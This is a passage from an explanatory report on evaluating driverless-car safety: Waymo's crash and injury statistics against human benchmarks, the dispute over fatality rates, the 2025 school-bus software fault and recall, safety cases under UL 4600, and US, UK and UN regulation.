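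Another objection is that driverless cars often have nobody inside to injure. Koopman told Zipper that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect using federal crash reports from all US operators. Among comparably severe crashes between 2021 and 2024, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving a driverless car, but in 44% when the driverless car had people in it. If that ratio applies to Waymo's whole record, having people in every car would raise its injury crashes from 183 to about 285. That is still 72% below the benchmark, or 59% below it without the adjustment for unreported crashes. Waymo also points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that they have deployed in its cars 95% less often than in the benchmark.

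Waymo chose these methods itself, so an independent check matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, published one in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers' (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

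These results are also evidence about perception, because a car that often failed to recognise what was ahead would run into it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Most of the remaining front-to-rear crashes are probably other drivers hitting a Waymo car from behind. Jang found the same pattern across the industry. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

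Perception errors about ordinary traffic therefore seem to cause fewer crashes in Waymo's cars than inattention and misjudgement cause among human drivers.

### What human drivers fail to notice

People also have more trouble with recognition than with control. Between 2005 and 2007, investigators for NHTSA's National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey examined more than 5,000 crashes and assigned the last critical failure before the crash to a driver in 94% of cases. Of these driver errors, 41% were in recognition, 33% in decisions and 11% in handling the car. The investigators worked backwards from the aftermath, so the percentages are rough, and the last failure is not the whole cause of a crash.

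However, "recognition" errors are different for human drivers and driverless cars. The survey's recognition errors were mostly inattention, distraction and not looking properly. A driver who is looking at a truck rarely fails to recognise it as a truck. A driverless car monitors its surroundings continuously, but it can misinterpret what it detects. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's Mcity test centre, told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which driverless cars crash or need a human to take over are routine for people. His estimate is informal, but it fits Waymo's recalls. Driverless cars have largely eliminated errors of inattention but introduced errors of interpretation, and the crash totals measure only the net effect.

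### The dispute over deaths

By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit and killed the rider. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that dividing deaths by miles gives Waymo a higher death rate than the average American driver.

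The Argument replied that this compares different quantities. Many fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle, so counting every fatal crash a fleet was in makes any fleet look worse when the result is compared with deaths per mile for all drivers. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles involved, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths.

| Method | Waymo, one per | Human drivers, one per |
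|---|---|---|
| Waymo's fatal crashes against all US deaths | 64 million miles | 80 million miles |
| Fatal crashes per vehicle on both sides | 64 million miles | 56 million miles |
| Deaths divided among the vehicles | 270 million miles | 80 million miles |

The second and third methods are fair, and Waymo does better than human drivers on both. But two crashes are too few to prove that it is safer. By the second method, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from one fatal crash per 18 million miles to one per 520 million, a range that includes the human rate.

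Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of death rates will take about 2 billion miles. Average drivers would have about 25 deaths over that distance, and a fleet that was 80% safer would have five. At its present pace, Waymo would need another eight years to reach 2 billion miles, or less if the fleet keeps growing. The company agrees that it cannot yet draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

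The Argument contends that policymakers need not wait, because a fleet with far fewer serious injuries will very probably have fewer deaths. This is reasonable, and three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58 is substantial evidence. The inference from injuries to deaths is weaker for rare perception failures, which might cause no minor crashes before they cause a fatal one. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But because these simulations recreate crashes that people had, they leave out any that only a driverless car would have.

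### New cities, new roads and other companies

Waymo's injury rate has been lower than the human rate in all five areas, so its safety record in one city is some evidence of how safe it will be in another. But the reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mainly because the human benchmark is much higher in San Francisco.

Atlanta, the newest of the five, shows how quickly local evidence builds up. Over 8.6 million miles there, Waymo had about seven injury crashes, compared with a human benchmark of about 56, which is already a convincing difference. Waymo had no serious injuries, compared with a benchmark of about two, but that would happen by chance 15% of the time even if its cars were no safer than human drivers.

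Waymo leaves freeways out of the record because it has driven few miles on them, but they account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Liu objects that it is unfair to compare Waymo's slow urban miles with human driving in general. The benchmark avoids this problem for city streets, since it uses similar streets, but it doesn't cover freeways. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November after they kept entering construction zones. The record also includes little driving in snow, because none of Waymo's five areas gets much.

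Other American companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate a crash rate. An IIHS spokesperson told Zipper in January 2026 that there was not enough data on Tesla's or Zoox's robotaxis to draw any conclusions. Tesla publishes crash rates for its supervised system, but those rates measure the car and its driver together. Its Cybercabs have been in commercial service only since September. Jang's comparison doesn't need mileage because it looks only at the kinds of crashes that occur. With Waymo left out, driverless cars were still rarely the ones to hit the vehicle ahead, but the sample is small and the comparison doesn't measure how often they crash.

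Baidu, the largest robotaxi operator in China, reported in late 2025 that it had one airbag deployment for about every 10 million kilometres (6 million miles). Waymo's figures work out at one per 20 million miles for airbags in its own cars and one per 3.4 million for airbags in any vehicle involved. Baidu's rate could therefore be better or worse than Waymo's, depending on which airbags Baidu counts. China also has no equivalent of the American crash reports that would let outsiders check Baidu's figure or compare it with local drivers.

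### When the software changes

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. Combining data in this way is common in car safety research, and Waymo argues that separating the miles by version would leave too few for a comparison. Koopman argues that a company should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because the old record may not apply to the new software.

If a version stays in use for two months and drives 35 million miles without a death, the rule of three shows only that its death rate is below one per 12 million miles, which is almost seven times the US average. Engineers would notice if a new version doubled the number of injury crashes, since Waymo would have about 23 in that time at its usual rate, but they would not notice a doubling of the death rate.

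Miles driven before a software update are still some evidence of safety, because most of the software usually stays the same. How much evidence they provide depends on what changed, and small changes can have effects that are hard to foresee.

#### The August 2025 release

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, and stay stopped until the signals end. Waymo's cars had a feature that made them move out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. This feature did not conflict with the school bus rule until Waymo released new software on 20 August 2025.

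That release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the software now sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car then drove past the bus to get out of the way. The feature for priority vehicles was older than the release, and the fault appeared only when it received the new predictions. A test of prediction accuracy alone might well have missed the fault.

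The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo later identified an incident on 22 September as the first. On 17 October, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after media reports of a case in Atlanta. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed software that prioritized staying stopped for the bus over getting out of the way.

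Before Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 cars on 10 December, its safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations but no collisions, so it would not have shown up in crash statistics.

#### Help from the Austin school district

The school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on all 519 of its buses. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Waymo told the district on 5 November that new software had fixed the problem. By 20 November, the district had recorded five more illegal passes. Some of these may have involved cars that Waymo had not yet updated. In a letter quoted by The Robot Report, the district described another illegal pass, one of 19 in all, that happened "while the student was still in the road".

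The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused. In early December, the district lent the company seven buses of different makes and a parking lot, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Two or three more violations occurred afterwards, and the total reached 24 by mid-January.

Such a test could not have shown that the cars stop reliably for the buses. By the rule of three, even if they had approached the buses 100 times and stopped correctly every time, their failure rate could still have been as high as 3%, which would mean dozens of violations across thousands of encounters in traffic. The test was better suited to collecting data, and Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had recorded "various light patterns and conditions" with the district.

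Human drivers often pass stopped buses illegally too. The district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or perhaps 3,500 in the period when Waymo's cars had 24, which is about 0.7% of the total. Waymo's cars did better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.7% of the traffic that met stopped buses. Neither the company nor the district has published their share of that traffic.

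#### The regulator's query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, RQ26006, to determine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

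This shows that the problem continued after the repair, but the repair may still have reduced it. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months, and the period after the repair was much longer, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if they had become rarer. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

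The later incidents may also have a different cause. The car that passed a bus in Austin in January had stopped, uncertain about the lights, and went ahead after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. That was a recognition problem, whereas the recall report describes a car that correctly determined it should wait and then changed its priorities. Fixing the fault described in the recall report would not necessarily fix the recognition problem.

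### Safety cases

Since no crash count can cover faults like this one, developers also make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main standard for driverless vehicles is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020 from a draft by Koopman. It requires the developer to state its claims, explain why the evidence supports them, and have an independent assessor look for gaps. The developer must also address long lists of hazards and common mistakes in reasoning. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a particular road test.

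A safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to test. For example, the claim that a car is acceptably safe in Austin might include the claim that it stays stopped for school buses, which several kinds of evidence could support.

| Evidence | What it can contribute | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of variations in traffic, timing and position | Bus lights that look different from the simulated ones |
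| Closed-course tests | Real sensors and real buses | Failures that occur less than a few times in 100 |
| Road data | Encounters nobody planned | Whatever the fleet has not met yet |
| Monitoring after release | Effects of an update in real traffic | Failures that nobody measures |

Engineers can use each kind of evidence to check another. They can repeat closed-course tests in simulation to see whether the results agree, and turn incidents on the road into new simulated scenarios.

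Outside testers can find safety problems before a driving system is on the road. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on Mcity's track. It passed 6 of 14 tests of basic competence and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average driver. The tests also uncovered previously unknown dangerous scenarios. Autoware is far less developed than a commercial robotaxi, so the result is not evidence about Waymo's safety, but testers could run the same tests on other systems.

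Unknown rare cases are the weakest part of a safety case. The developer can argue thoroughly about every hazard on its list, but it must also claim that the unlisted hazards add little risk in total. It can support that claim with the rate at which its cars still encounter new kinds of unexpected events. But as the example of the two worlds showed, a billion miles of testing can leave almost all of the risk in place if there are enough different rare cases.

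UL 4600 therefore requires developers to keep testing the argument after release. They choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show a claim to be false even if nobody had been hurt. For school buses, an indicator could be the number of times a car moves while a stop arm is out. Waymo's monitoring detected the fault about a month after the release had reached most of the fleet. But outsiders had an unusually good record of this failure because Austin had cameras on 519 buses, whereas no cameras cover every rope, hose or fallen cable that a car might misinterpret.

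Waymo says that it uses its safety case, not its crash comparison, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. The comparison then serves as a check on that decision. This is the right order, because a version has a crash record only after the public has been exposed to its risk.

### A better average or no unreasonable failures?

People who accept the same evidence can still disagree about whether a driverless car is safe enough. One standard is a lower average crash rate than that of human drivers. If a fleet causes fewer injuries than the drivers it replaces, delaying it leads to avoidable deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled this choice and found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

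The other standard is that a car should have no repeatable, unreasonable failure, however safe it is on average. By this standard, Waymo could not offset driving past school buses with fewer collisions at intersections, because the children who cross in front of the bus bear a new risk while other people get the benefit. A software fault also repeats across thousands of cars until somebody corrects it. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, presents a related argument that a drug company cannot skip the rules for trials by pointing out that people would have died of cancer anyway. He finds both sides compelling.

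Critics also question using the average human driver as the target. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car could beat it and still do worse than a sober, attentive driver.

A regulator could require both standards, using the average standard to judge whether the fleet reduces harm overall and the other to identify faults the developer still has to fix. The standards conflict when a fleet that is safer on average has a serious fault that nobody can repair quickly. The regulator can then often restrict the cars without banning them, as California did on its freeways.

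#### The United States

The federal government does not approve driverless cars before they go on sale or into service. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which mainly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, not how well a vehicle drives itself. NHTSA can act afterwards if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. Federal practice therefore comes closest to the second standard, applied after deployment. The school-bus recall went ahead even though no collision had occurred and thousands of human drivers had broken the same law.

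States can require permits, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles has long required companies to report when a safety driver takes over from a car under test. How often that happens depends partly on how cautious the driver is. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) proposes replacing these reports with ones on mileage, traffic violations, cars stuck in the road and hard braking. Companies would report hard braking when a test car decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The braking reports would reveal some false alarms that never lead to a crash.

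#### Britain and the United Nations

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because careful and competent drivers are not drunk or looking at a phone. The principles must also aim to make the roads safer overall, which is similar to requiring automated vehicles to be safer than the average driver. A vehicle needs authorisation before it may drive itself, and the authorities can later withdraw that authorisation.

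UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, and applies in the EU, Britain and Japan, among other places. It requires that the system not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. For a car cutting in ahead, the regulation specifies a model of a competent driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. A developer can simulate thousands of these manoeuvres and check whether its system avoids every collision the model driver would avoid. The regulation does not specify how long a competent driver would take to recognise a closed lane or an officer's raised hand. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, drafted since, calls for a safety case and monitoring in service.
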